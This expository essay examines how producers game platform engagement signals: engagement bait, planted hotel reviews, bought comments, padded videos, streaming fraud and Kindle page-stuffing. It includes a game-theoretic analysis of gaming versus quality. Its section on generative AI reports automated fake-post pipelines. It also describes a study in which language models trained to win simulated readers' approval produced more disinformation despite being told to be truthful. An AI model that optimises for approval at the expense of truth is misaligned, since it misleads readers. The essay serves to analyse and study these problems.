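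Facebook responded by making such posts less prominent, at first focusing on pages that frequently asked for likes, comments and shares. More than three years later, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced that the company would demote individual posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to recognise them. X's measures of July 2026 suggest that engagement bait has survived on other platforms too. Producers can reword a request for likes once a platform learns to detect the old version.

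A post can also provoke engagement without asking for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of Twitter messages in which each additional moral-emotional word was correlated with a 12% higher chance of being shared. Writers who use such words may differ in other ways, but few changes to a post take less effort than adding a word. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later tell the company they dislike it.

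Producers can also get engagement with little effort by copying popular posts. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere. Some of their followers no doubt enjoyed it, but Facebook's users had said in 2014 that they tended to find repeatedly uploaded photos and videos less relevant. When the company gave less prominence to pages that relied on them, people hid 10% fewer posts from pages.

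Signals that take users more effort are harder to solicit. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally found that long comments were worth more than short ones for keeping users on the platform, and reposts with added text more than reposts without. The shops' prices follow a similar order, with comments the most expensive. But effort doesn't guarantee approval. Someone may write three paragraphs under Ben's video because he insulted their favourite player.

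### What happens when a signal requires a purchase

A platform can make faking much more expensive by accepting a signal only from people who have paid for something. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) studied the effect on hotel reviews. TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone, while the booking site Expedia accepted them only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A hotelier planting a review on Expedia therefore had to book with a credit card, which also made the reviewer easier to identify.

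The researchers collected reviews of 2,931 American hotels from TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. The sites attract different people, and TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher overall, averaging 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia, so a difference in averages alone wouldn't show cheating. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap between the two sites was larger for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had more reason to cheat.

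An independent hotel with a small owner has the most reason to plant reviews. When a company that owns 41 hotels plants a review, only one hotel benefits, but all 41 may suffer if the company is caught. After an executive of an Irish hotel solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

The pattern of reviews fitted this reasoning:

| Comparison | Estimated extra reviews on TripAdvisor | Average per hotel |
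|---|---|---|
| Independent hotel with a small owner, against a chain hotel with a large owner | About 7 more five-star reviews | 37 five-star reviews |
| Hotel near an independent hotel with a small owner, against an isolated hotel | About 6 more one- and two-star reviews | 30 one- and two-star reviews |

The second row is the stronger evidence because it is harder to explain without cheating. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews, but it is harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. Mayzlin and colleagues also found that the increase in bad reviews was smaller when a neighbour belonged to a company with many hotels, as they predicted. Their method detects only differences between types of hotel, so it can't show how many reviews on TripAdvisor were fake in total.

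The bad reviews also show that any signal that lets people express disapproval has a weakness that clicks don't. Producers can use such a signal to push a rival down the ranking, which helps them as much as moving up. Ben could pay people to give Ana one star, for example, but he can't lower her click count.

Requiring a booking adds a cost to every fake review, whereas a phone check adds one only when somebody opens an account. It also reduces the amount of honest data. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia, which requires a booking, and 120 on TripAdvisor, which doesn't, and fewer reviews make the estimate of what guests thought noisier. A platform for free videos couldn't copy the rule directly, because its users don't buy anything. It can check that an account seems real and that the video played, but a determined producer can pass both checks for far less than the price of a hotel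 room.

### How generative AI changes the cost

If comments are expensive because somebody has to write them, software that writes well should make them cheaper. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how much of the work they could automate. A spreadsheet held descriptions of the posts they wanted, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text, other tools created pictures and videos, and a separate service published the results. After the initial setup, the system needed no human help. They estimate that €10 pays for hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

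Fake commenters are also becoming harder to recognise. For the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% as fake. The fake accounts wrote in several languages, varied their style and responded to the context of a conversation, whereas older bots mostly posted repetitive messages and interacted with one another.

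It is less clear that AI has already made comments cheap to buy. Surfshark still found them the most expensive signal in August 2026, even though its prices are for random positive comments, which take hardly any skill to write. Buyers may now be paying mostly for accounts that can comment without being removed, or the two shops may be charging as much as customers will pay. In the NATO experiment's advert test, however, the researchers bought 17,442 comments for €121, or 0.7 cents each. That average was low partly because they received more than three times as many comments on Instagram as they had ordered. AI reduces only the cost of writing, so someone posting an AI-written hotel review on Expedia would still have to book a room.

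AI also helps producers find out which words attract clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Meta built to do this for advertisers. The researchers took past adverts that differed only in their text and recorded which version had the higher click-through rate, the share of people shown an advert who click on it. They used these pairs to train a model that scores advertising text, then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text with high scores.

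In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, a model trained on clicks to write advert text, or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama had 6.7% higher click-through rates and created 18.5% more versions of their text. Some of the extra clicks may have come from clearer descriptions that helped people find products they wanted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real goal is usually a purchase, but they trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable measure. Training on clicks does not favour a clear description over an enticing one if both get the same number of clicks.

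El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for harmful effects of such training. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts based on news articles. Each model wrote two posts per article, and twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning post. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

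After this second kind of training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. The share containing disinformation, such as an inflated death toll, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though the model was instructed to be truthful. Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time, and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training for an audience doesn't always make posts less truthful. The win rates also don't show whether the posts became better written or just more effective as bait, because they count how often readers chose a post regardless of the reasons they gave.

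Simulated readers may also behave differently from real ones. El and Zou checked this for a related task, in which Llama wrote sales pitches for products. Real people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so at least some of what the model learned from the simulation worked on humans. A producer could use the same method to test hundreds of titles before showing any to viewers, and would learn faster what a platform's users will click on.

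## Do users gain when gaming becomes more expensive?

Platforms delete fake accounts and demote clickbait to make gaming harder. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's model of a contest between Ana and Ben, this helps users only if some producers can game more easily than others or if gaming makes the content worse. Their model treats the quality of each video as fixed. Immorlica and colleagues let producers choose quality as well, and prove that users can consume lower-quality content when gaming becomes harder, though users are still better off in the paper's main example.

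### The model

Two or more creators each make one post and decide how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. The main example is the one about retweets, where gaming means making the post more offensive. Three formulas describe what follows from these choices:

engagement = quality + gaming

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

user's utility = quality − gaming ÷ t + α

γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality. It lies between 0 and 1, so raising engagement through gaming always costs less than raising it through quality. The user's tolerance, t, determines how much gaming bothers them. At a tolerance of 1, one unit of gaming cancels the benefit of one unit of quality. The baseline utility, α, is what a post made with no effort is worth to the user. Utility is measured relative to the best alternative use of the user's time, which has a utility of zero.

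The creators first choose their posts without seeing each other's. A user then arrives, and the platform excludes any post that would give this user negative utility. It recommends the remaining post with the highest engagement, and the user consumes it. The recommended creator earns 1, but every creator incurs the cost of making a post.

Users may dislike a high-quality post, because a carefully researched post can be so provocative that it is unpleasant to read. The model also assumes that users can judge a post accurately before consuming it.

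### Why quality and gaming rise together

Suppose γ is 0.5, and tolerance and baseline utility are both 1. A creator who wants an engagement of 1.5 could get it in many ways, including these:

| Quality | Gaming | Creator's cost | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

A post with only gaming and no quality would take the least effort to produce, but the user would refuse it. The least-effort post the user will accept has 1.25 units of gaming and just enough quality to bring the user's utility up to zero.

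The same reasoning applies at any level of engagement. The baseline utility lets a creator use up to one unit of gaming without investing in quality. Each further unit requires another unit of quality to keep the user from leaving. Creators who aim for more engagement therefore add both. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are identical and gaming has some cost, a post with more gaming never has less quality than a post with less gaming (Theorem 3). This could explain why a well-researched article might carry a lurid headline.

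Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in data that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected from 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated how angry each tweet's author seemed on a five-point scale. Many people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 sets of responses, which Immorlica and colleagues describe as 1,730 participants.

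Immorlica and colleagues used the author's anger as a measure of gaming and the number of favourites, as Twitter then called likes, as a measure of quality. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive if angrier tweets tend to have more favourites:

| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Political | 0.09 | 0.14 |
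| Non-political | 0.05 | 0.00 |

All but the last of these correlations are statistically significant, but all are weak. A correlation of 0.13 means anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favourites. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets separately, so part of it probably reflects differences between the two kinds rather than a tendency to combine anger with quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because participants used the anger scale differently.

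A more serious problem is that favourites are themselves an engagement signal. If anger attracts favourites directly, angry tweets will get more favourites even if they are no better than other tweets. In the data, this would look the same as what the model predicts.

Other studies suggest that likes are a poor measure of quality. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that on all seven platforms it examined, a given user's posts got more engagement when they linked to lower-quality news sources. *The theoretical impact of AI-based quality evaluation of short-video health information* reports a rank correlation of only 0.05 between a video's likes and its quality score. A convincing test of Theorem 3 would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on engagement.

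### Less gaming, but also less quality

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only creators, and tolerance and baseline utility are both 1. Neither can settle on one kind of post, because the other could beat it by adding slightly more gaming and quality. So at equilibrium, both vary their posts unpredictably. The chance of winning with any post they might make equals its cost, so both break even on average.

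If gaming is free, both creators use at least one unit of it, and their only cost is the quality needed to offset any gaming beyond that. A post with a quality of 0.3 costs 0.3, so it must win 30% of the time to break even. For this to hold at every level of quality, each creator's quality must be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The platform recommends the post with more gaming, which also has more quality, so the user consumes the higher of the two qualities, which averages 2/3. But every post contains just enough gaming to bring the user's utility down to zero.

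Now suppose gaming costs half as much as quality. A post with one unit of gaming and no quality costs 0.5, and winning is worth 1, so the post must win half the time. That means half of each creator's posts have less than one unit of gaming and no quality. The other half have between 1 and 4/3 units of gaming, and between 0 and 1/3 units of quality. Creators go no further because a post with 4/3 units of gaming and 1/3 of a unit of quality already costs 1.

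There are then three possibilities:

| Posts containing some quality | Probability | Average quality consumed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 5/36, or 0.14 | 1/12, or 0.08 |

The user gets positive utility only when neither post contains any quality. The amount of gaming in each post is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The platform picks the post with more gaming, which averages 2/3, so the user gets 1/3 of the baseline utility.

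The paper's formulas give the following averages for other costs, along with two other ways of choosing posts:

| How the platform chooses | Cost of gaming relative to quality | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
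| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

The user's utility in this example is 1 plus quality minus gaming. As gaming becomes more expensive, creators cut gaming by more than they cut quality, so the user's utility rises even though the posts are lower in quality.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls as gaming gets harder when users are identical, for any number of creators (Theorem 4). A creator won't put in effort worth more than 1 to win a recommendation worth 1, so when gaming takes more of that effort, less is left for quality. If users are more tolerant, quality can disappear. At a tolerance of 5, creators put nothing into quality once a unit of gaming takes at least a fifth as much effort as a unit of quality, because they reach their effort limit before gaming annoys users enough that quality is needed to keep them.

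The paper presents this theorem as a reason for platforms to publish their metrics, since that would make gaming easier. But its formulas imply that in this example, with identical users, easier gaming never makes users better off, and makes them worse off whenever the baseline utility is positive. Creators add quality only to compensate for the extra gaming, so users gain nothing from it overall.

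Ana and Ben break even here whatever gaming costs, because competition eliminates any gain. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's contest, by contrast, producers benefited when gaming was expensive because they wasted less effort.

### Why random recommendation can be better

If the platform picks a post at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so Ana and Ben put in none. Their posts contain neither quality nor gaming, and the user gets the baseline utility of 1. Ranking by engagement gives the user less than 1 at every cost of gaming the paper considers.

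Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds for identical users in their main example whenever the baseline utility is positive (Theorem 9). Under engagement ranking, creators add gaming first and improve quality only when the user would otherwise leave. So no post is worth more to the user than one made without effort, and almost all are worth less. If the baseline utility is zero or negative, the user gets zero utility under both methods.

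The theorem is a weak argument for recommending real posts at random. Random recommendation does well in the model partly because effortless posts are already worth reading. The platform also excludes any post that would give the user negative utility, so it never shows spam. All creators in the model are equally capable, so the platform loses nothing by not looking for talent. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's contest, where Ana's video was better from the start, ranking by clicks did better than a random choice as long as gaming was equally hard for both producers.

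The Twitter study can't settle the question either. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they had rated, and tweets in the engagement-ranked feed scored slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the chronological feed already reflects users' choices of whom to follow, and the people they follow may have learned to write what the ranking algorithm rewards. Theorem 9 compares what creators would produce under different ranking methods, which a comparison of two feeds on the same platform can't show.

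Ranking directly by quality does better than either method, with a utility of 1.67 in the example. Creators then have no reason to game and still compete to improve their posts. Immorlica and colleagues treat this as an ideal because platforms often can't observe quality, but they suggest that even a rough estimate from user feedback might be worth using.

### When users differ

Real users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, and several of the results change when the model allows for this:

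| Result | Identical users | Users with different tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with more gaming have at least as much quality | True if gaming has a cost | True among posts aimed at the same type of user, but not necessarily overall |
| Quality consumed falls as gaming becomes more expensive | True in the main example until quality reaches zero | Not proved |
| Free gaming leads to as much quality as ranking by quality | True in the main example | Can be false |
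| Ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality | True in the main example | Can be false |
| Ranking by engagement is worse for users than random recommendation | True in the main example if baseline utility is positive | Can be true or false |

Quality can fall sharply because a creator may have to choose which users to please. A post with enough gaming to win over tolerant users will drive others away. If there are ten equally common types of user with sufficiently different tolerances, each type is worth only a tenth of the audience, so a creator has no reason to put more than about 0.1 into quality to win it. Immorlica and colleagues show that, in this case, with two creators and free gaming, the average quality consumed is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranks by quality.

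Ranking by engagement can be a worse choice than ranking by quality even for a platform that cares only about engagement. In another of the paper's examples with free gaming, users fall into a very large number of types, with tolerances from almost 0 to about 1.7. According to the paper's formulas, ranking by engagement produces an average engagement of at most 0.62, while ranking by quality produces 0.67. This small difference arises because creators respond to the ranking. With a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement would by definition produce the most engagement.

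Differences between users can also benefit them. A tolerant user sometimes receives a post made for someone fussier, which is better than it needed to be to keep the tolerant user from leaving. In a version of the model based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues find cases with two similar types of user where this makes engagement ranking better than random recommendation. Random recommendation is better when the two types are very different.

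### Relative cost and the option to leave

The paper considers only cases where gaming is cheaper than quality. If we extend the example so that a unit of gaming costs more than a unit of quality, creators have no reason to game. They raise engagement through quality alone, and the user gets the same utility, 1.67, as when the platform ranks by quality.

As the cost of gaming rises towards the cost of quality, the average quality consumed in the example falls from 0.67 almost to zero. Once gaming costs more than quality, the average returns to 0.67. This change is sudden because each unit of effort costs the same as the last. If each unit cost more than the last, the change would probably be more gradual.

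Creators choose the cheaper method, so a platform can also help by making quality cheaper. If Ben could license match footage for less than it costs him to get the same clicks with a misleading title, he would license the footage. But likes sell for a cent or two each, so quality will probably rarely be cheaper unless the platform also catches most of the fakes.

Bought likes don't fit the model exactly, because they don't bother the user, but they resemble gaming when tolerance is extremely high. Creators can then buy engagement without having to compensate users with better content, so they invest nothing in quality. The user still gets almost the baseline utility of 1, but misses the improvements that would have raised it to 1.67.

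The option to leave matters just as much. As long as gaming is cheaper than quality, creators invest in quality only because users would otherwise refuse their posts. We can see this by changing the example so that users have to consume whatever the platform recommends:

| Cost of gaming relative to quality | Utility if users can refuse | Utility if users can't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | −2.33 |
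| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Creators now invest nothing in quality, and only the expense of gaming limits how much of it they do. Making gaming more expensive therefore helps these users far more.

Real users probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Someone who clicks on a misleading title can reject the video only after the platform has recorded the click. People may also keep using a feed out of habit. In the study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, participants' desire to see more political tweets like the ones they were shown was 0.18 standard deviations lower for the engagement-ranked feed than for the chronological one. Experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. These findings suggest that showing people content they want less doesn't necessarily drive them away, though the political tweets may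 still have been better than nothing, and the extra time may have gone on other tweets.

Better alternatives also help users who can leave. When gaming is free in the original example, users are no better off than if they had spent their time on something else. If a rival platform then offered them 0.5 more than that, Ana and Ben would have to game less or improve their posts to keep their audience. Users would gain the full 0.5, even if they never switched.

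## Is watch time harder to game than clicks?

A misleading title raises clicks much more than watch time, because disappointed viewers soon leave. Suppose the 50 people who like Ben's bedroom video watch it for four minutes each, a total of 12,000 seconds. If he then falsely promises match footage in the title, 30 more people click, and each leaves after five seconds. His clicks rise by 60%, but his watch time rises by only 150 seconds, or about 1%.

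Ben can adapt by telling viewers at the start that the footage is coming at the end. If the 30 people wait two minutes before giving up, they add 3,600 seconds, and his watch time rises by 30%. That is half the percentage increase he got in clicks, but the trick wastes an hour of viewers' time, compared with two and a half minutes for the misleading title alone.

Watch time also has the advantage that, unlike most signals, every play produces some. Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra's *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* reports about 11 likes, 3 shares and 0.04 comments for every 100 plays that counted as successful, based on a week of data from a large short-video app. More data means less noise, and in Milli and colleagues' model a less noisy signal should get more weight.

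### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's engineers were training its recommender system to maximise clicks. View counts surged, but Business Insider reports that the team then noticed users hopping from video to video. In March 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time when suggesting videos, and in October it announced that it was doing the same in search.

YouTube told creators in 2012 that it now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. A producer who kept people waiting for footage that never came might therefore lose credit if annoyed viewers left the site.

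YouTube summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching". It said total viewing time rose immediately and the average view became longer, but gave no figures. In its later blog post about the tennis fan, YouTube said views had immediately fallen by 20%.

Press coverage from the time conflicts with part of this account. Softpedia reported that the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen. If views drop by 20%, each must last 25% longer to keep the total steady, and Softpedia's figures show an increase of only 17%. The two sources may be describing different months, so the figures don't show which is right.

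There is even less evidence about whether people came back more often. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later YouTube post for the claim that retention rose in the long term, but in that post YouTube mentions only the drop in views and its belief that it was giving viewers more value. In 2012, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but this is weak evidence because ranking by watch time should increase it whether or not people enjoy themselves more.

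Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a replacement called "quality watch time". One of YouTube's own tests supports the critics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Sensational videos had apparently increased watch time in the short run but reduced it in the long run.

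### Filling time without holding attention

Creators began adapting within months of the 2012 change. Some told YouTube they had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. Others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work, because its target was the length of the whole session and people may abandon a video that drags.

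Whether padding works depends on how many viewers it drives away. Suppose people watch 40% of a ten-minute video on average, or four minutes. If its maker pads it to 15 minutes, watch time rises as long as people watch more than 27% of the new version. Padding at the end adds little, because most viewers have already left. It works better just before the part they came for, so a cook might tell a long story before revealing the recipe.

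Withholding the ending is harder to classify, because good thrillers do it too. It counts as quality investment if viewers enjoy the suspense and as gaming if they would have preferred the answer straight away, but their watch time is the same in both cases. Some content also keeps people watching when they would rather stop, which is a reason to ask users what they think.

Watch time can also accumulate when nobody is paying attention. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, and background play lets a video run while the user cooks or sleeps. A platform could ignore time when nobody has touched the screen for a while, but it would then undervalue recordings of rain. People play these to fall asleep, so the recordings are useful even though listeners sleep through most of them.

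### Why producers bunch just above a threshold

Many platforms count a view or a play only after it has lasted a certain time. This removes accidental clicks, but it makes one particular second far more valuable than any other. Suppose a music service pays 0.4 cents for each play that reaches 30 seconds, and a listener leaves a playlist running for an hour. If one producer made all the tracks, the payment would depend on their length:

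| Length of each track | Plays in an hour | Payment for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 144 | $0 |
| 31 seconds | 116 | $0.46 |
| 60 seconds | 60 | $0.24 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | $0.08 |

A track shorter than 30 seconds earns nothing, and making it longer than 30 seconds adds no revenue but uses up time in which another track could have earned a payment. The most profitable length is therefore just over 30 seconds, perhaps with a small margin for listeners who skip the ending. Few people would choose to hear an hour of 31-second songs, but they might not notice how short the tracks are in a playlist of background noise.

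Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds. It pays from a shared pool instead of at a fixed rate, but a track's share still depends on its number of counted plays. The 30-second rule is only a small obstacle to automated accounts. In 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using such accounts to play AI-generated songs on several services and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith had calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, that would bring in about $3,300 a day.

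An account that plays 636 songs in 24 hours can give each one about 136 seconds, more than four times what Spotify's threshold requires. Longer plays take more of a human listener's attention, but automating them takes almost no extra effort, and an operator who wants more hours can add accounts. Deezer, a French streaming service, said in 2025 that up to 70% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent. But these tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of all its plays, and the fraud estimate depends on Deezer's own detection methods.

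A threshold can also apply to the length of the item. X's published ranking code gives credit for a predicted "quality view" only if the video is longer than a set minimum. Someone whose video falls just short could qualify by adding a few seconds of silence at the end, even if nobody watched that part.

### Kindle Unlimited

Amazon has tried both a threshold and a payment for each unit consumed. In 2014 it launched Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that lets readers borrow e-books, most of them self-published, for a monthly fee, then $9.99. Amazon pays the self-published authors out of a shared fund. Its measure of reading directly determines their pay, so they have the same reason to raise that measure as they would if it determined their ranking.

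At first, Kindle Unlimited paid an author a fee whenever a borrower got through 10% of a book. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* puts the fee at between $1.33 and $1.40, whatever the book's length, in the months before the switch to per-page payment. Short books met the threshold sooner, since 10% of a 20-page booklet is two pages. Some writers responded with short works and excerpts, or published a book one chapter at a time. Gaughran's *Amazon Takes Aim At Scammers But Hits Authors* describes junk booklets of a few pages that still earned the full fee.

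In July 2015, Amazon began to pay for each page a customer read for the first time. It said authors had asked for payments that better reflected the length of books and how much of them people read. Washington Independent Review of Books' *Rethinking Amazon’s pay-per-page system* compares the two systems for books of 40 and 400 pages, using a rate of $0.0058 per page. The last two rows of this table extend the comparison:

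| What the author publishes | Pages a reader had to reach under the old rule | Old payment | New payment if read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-page book | 4 | $1.40 | $0.23 |
| One 400-page book | 40 | $1.40 | $2.32 |
| The same 400 pages as ten books | 4 in each | $14.00 | $2.32 |
| One 3,000-page book | 300 | $1.40 | $17.40 |

Cutting a novel into ten pieces had multiplied its earnings by ten, but the new rule removed that gain. It also hurt honest authors of short books. The blogger Packer calculated that a borrower now had to read 243 pages for the author to earn the old fee of $1.38, and few children's books were that long. Very long books had become the most profitable.

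Amazon had anticipated the simplest form of padding and counted pages in a standard layout, so a larger font or wider spacing wouldn't help, as Engadget's *Amazon will pay some authors based on how many pages you read* (2015) pointed out. But authors could still add text, and some filled the back of a new book with their older ones, a practice that became known as book stuffing. GeekWire describes a romance author whose e-books were four to eight times as long as a typical novel. In one, the book named on the cover made up less than a fifth of the text.

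Readers would normally stop when the story ended, so padding alone earned little. Authors got around this by exploiting the fact that Amazon recorded only the last position in the book when the device synchronised with its servers, not which pages a person had looked at. *Scammers Exploiting Kindle Unlimited To Fake Book Reads For Quick Profits* quotes the author Ann Christy on a trick that used a first-page link offering a chance to win a tablet and a gift card. Clicking the link took readers to the back of a 3,000-page book, and Amazon then paid for 3,000 unread pages.

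*Also From 2015* (Cader, 2016) reports that the American rate had fallen to $0.0046 per page by December 2015. Even at that rate, one click could earn almost $14, more than the reader's monthly subscription cost. The same flaw could deprive honest authors of payment. Christy notes that if someone read a whole book offline and flipped back to the front before the device synchronised, Amazon recorded no pages.

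A reader who jumped to the end of a stuffed book lost very little, since the subscription cost the same. Other authors bore most of the loss, because the fund was fixed each month and every fake page reduced the payment for real ones. The falling rate per page is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Dividing December's fund of $13.5 million by the American rate gives roughly 2.9 billion pages, up from 1.9 billion in June, but much of that increase may have come from new subscribers.

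### How Amazon responded

Amazon changed its rules repeatedly over the next few years. In February 2016 it recalculated the length of every book, and Packer reports in *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount* that some novelists' page counts fell by 10% or more. Amazon also limited payment to 3,000 pages per customer for any one title. This capped the gain from a single click, but a book could still earn payment for about ten novels' worth of stuffing.

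Amazon then cracked down on books with the table of contents at the back, because a reader who jumped there could be counted as having reached the end. As TeleRead explains, many honest authors and some large publishers also put it there, to leave more room for the story in the free preview. The crackdown took one novelist's book off sale during part of a promotion and ruined its sales rank. A rule against a particular format is easy to enforce, but it affects everyone who uses the format, whatever their reasons.

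In 2018, Amazon said that bonus material should make up no more than about 10% of a book. In September 2017, it had begun arbitration against several authors, publishers and marketers. One of them had allegedly offered to use hundreds of fake customer accounts to increase the number of pages read in authors' books, which limits on a book's contents could not prevent.

Amazon renamed Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+ in October 2026 and added more audiobooks (Campbell, 2026, *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*). Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* states that authors still earn only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a given page, so they earn nothing extra when a subscriber listens to a chapter after reading it. Authors may not offer prizes, discounts or bonus content in exchange for reading, and Amazon monitors accounts for manipulation. However, audiobooks bring back the problem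 of background play, since a recording can run to the end with nobody listening.

Most of the evidence about Kindle Unlimited comes from authors and journalists, who noticed the worst abuses but didn't measure how typical they were. The closest quantitative study, *Incentivizing Mass Creativity*, examines another publishing platform, where writers release books in instalments. That platform introduced a higher commission rate for writers who produced more than a set amount. In the months when writers passed that threshold, readers were more likely to continue from one chapter of a book to the next. Under the old flat rate, the study found no significant link between writing that much and readers continuing.

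A threshold on output therefore needn't lead to worse work. But writers may produce more in months when a story is going well, and the bonus would then reward good chapters without causing them. The study also measures quality by whether readers go on to the next chapter, which a writer can encourage by ending each chapter on a cliffhanger.

### Correcting for length

Even without padding, long items tend to collect more watch time than short ones, which researchers call duration bias. Suppose people watch an average of 24 seconds of Ana's 30-second clip and 60 seconds of Ben's five-minute video. A platform that ranks by total watch time will rank Ben's higher, although most of his viewers left early and most of Ana's stayed almost to the end.

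Dividing watch time by video length gives Ana 80% and Ben 20%, which corrects the bias toward long videos but introduces one toward short videos. Saket and colleagues point out that people are more likely to watch 10 seconds of a 20-second video than 200 seconds of a 400-second one. Short videos did much better when the researchers counted a view as successful if it passed the halfway point, while long videos did better when they required more than 20 seconds instead.

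They therefore tested measures that compare each view with views of similar videos. One sorts videos into groups by length, such as 20 to 34 seconds and 35 to 49 seconds, and uses past viewing in each group to set the threshold. Another takes all videos of the same length, to the nearest second, and calculates what percentage of views a given view outlasted. Each method gives producers a different way to respond:

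| What the platform rewards | Bias | What producers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total seconds | Towards long videos | Pad, or delay what viewers came for |
| More than 20 seconds watched | Towards long videos | Hold back the main point until second 21 |
| More than half watched | Towards short videos | Trim, or cut one video into several |
| Passing a threshold for the length group | Small within each group | Move just across a boundary if the next group's threshold is easier |
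| Percentile among videos of the same length | Small | Choose a length at which most videos hold viewers badly |

Delaying the main point can help a producer under every one of these rules, because none of them measures why people stayed. Under the percentile rule, though, if everyone who makes 60-second videos does this, none of them gains an advantage and viewers still lose time.

Saket and colleagues trained recommenders on several of these measures and tested how well each recommender found videos that users later liked. The one trained on a measure combining seconds watched with the percentile found 41% of those videos, compared with 39% for the halfway rule and 38% for the thresholds by length group. They ran this test on a single day of existing data, so producers had no chance to respond to the new measures. The gains are small, and a producer who learned the rule might eliminate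 them.

Correcting for length can also remove information the platform needs. Someone who watches 40 minutes of an hour-long lecture may well value it more than a 30-second clip they watched to the end. Amazon moved in the opposite direction in 2015 because authors had complained that a novel earned the same as a pamphlet. The platform would have to know whether the extra minutes were worthwhile to the viewer, which watch time doesn't measure.

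## Do delayed signals such as return visits resist gaming?

A trick that raises clicks and watch time can reduce return visits, because viewers decide whether to come back after they have discovered the trick. Ben's false title gets clicks because viewers haven't seen the video yet, and his promise of footage at the end adds watch time while they are still hoping to see it. By the next evening, the people who waited two minutes for nothing have had time to regret it, and some of them may open a different app.

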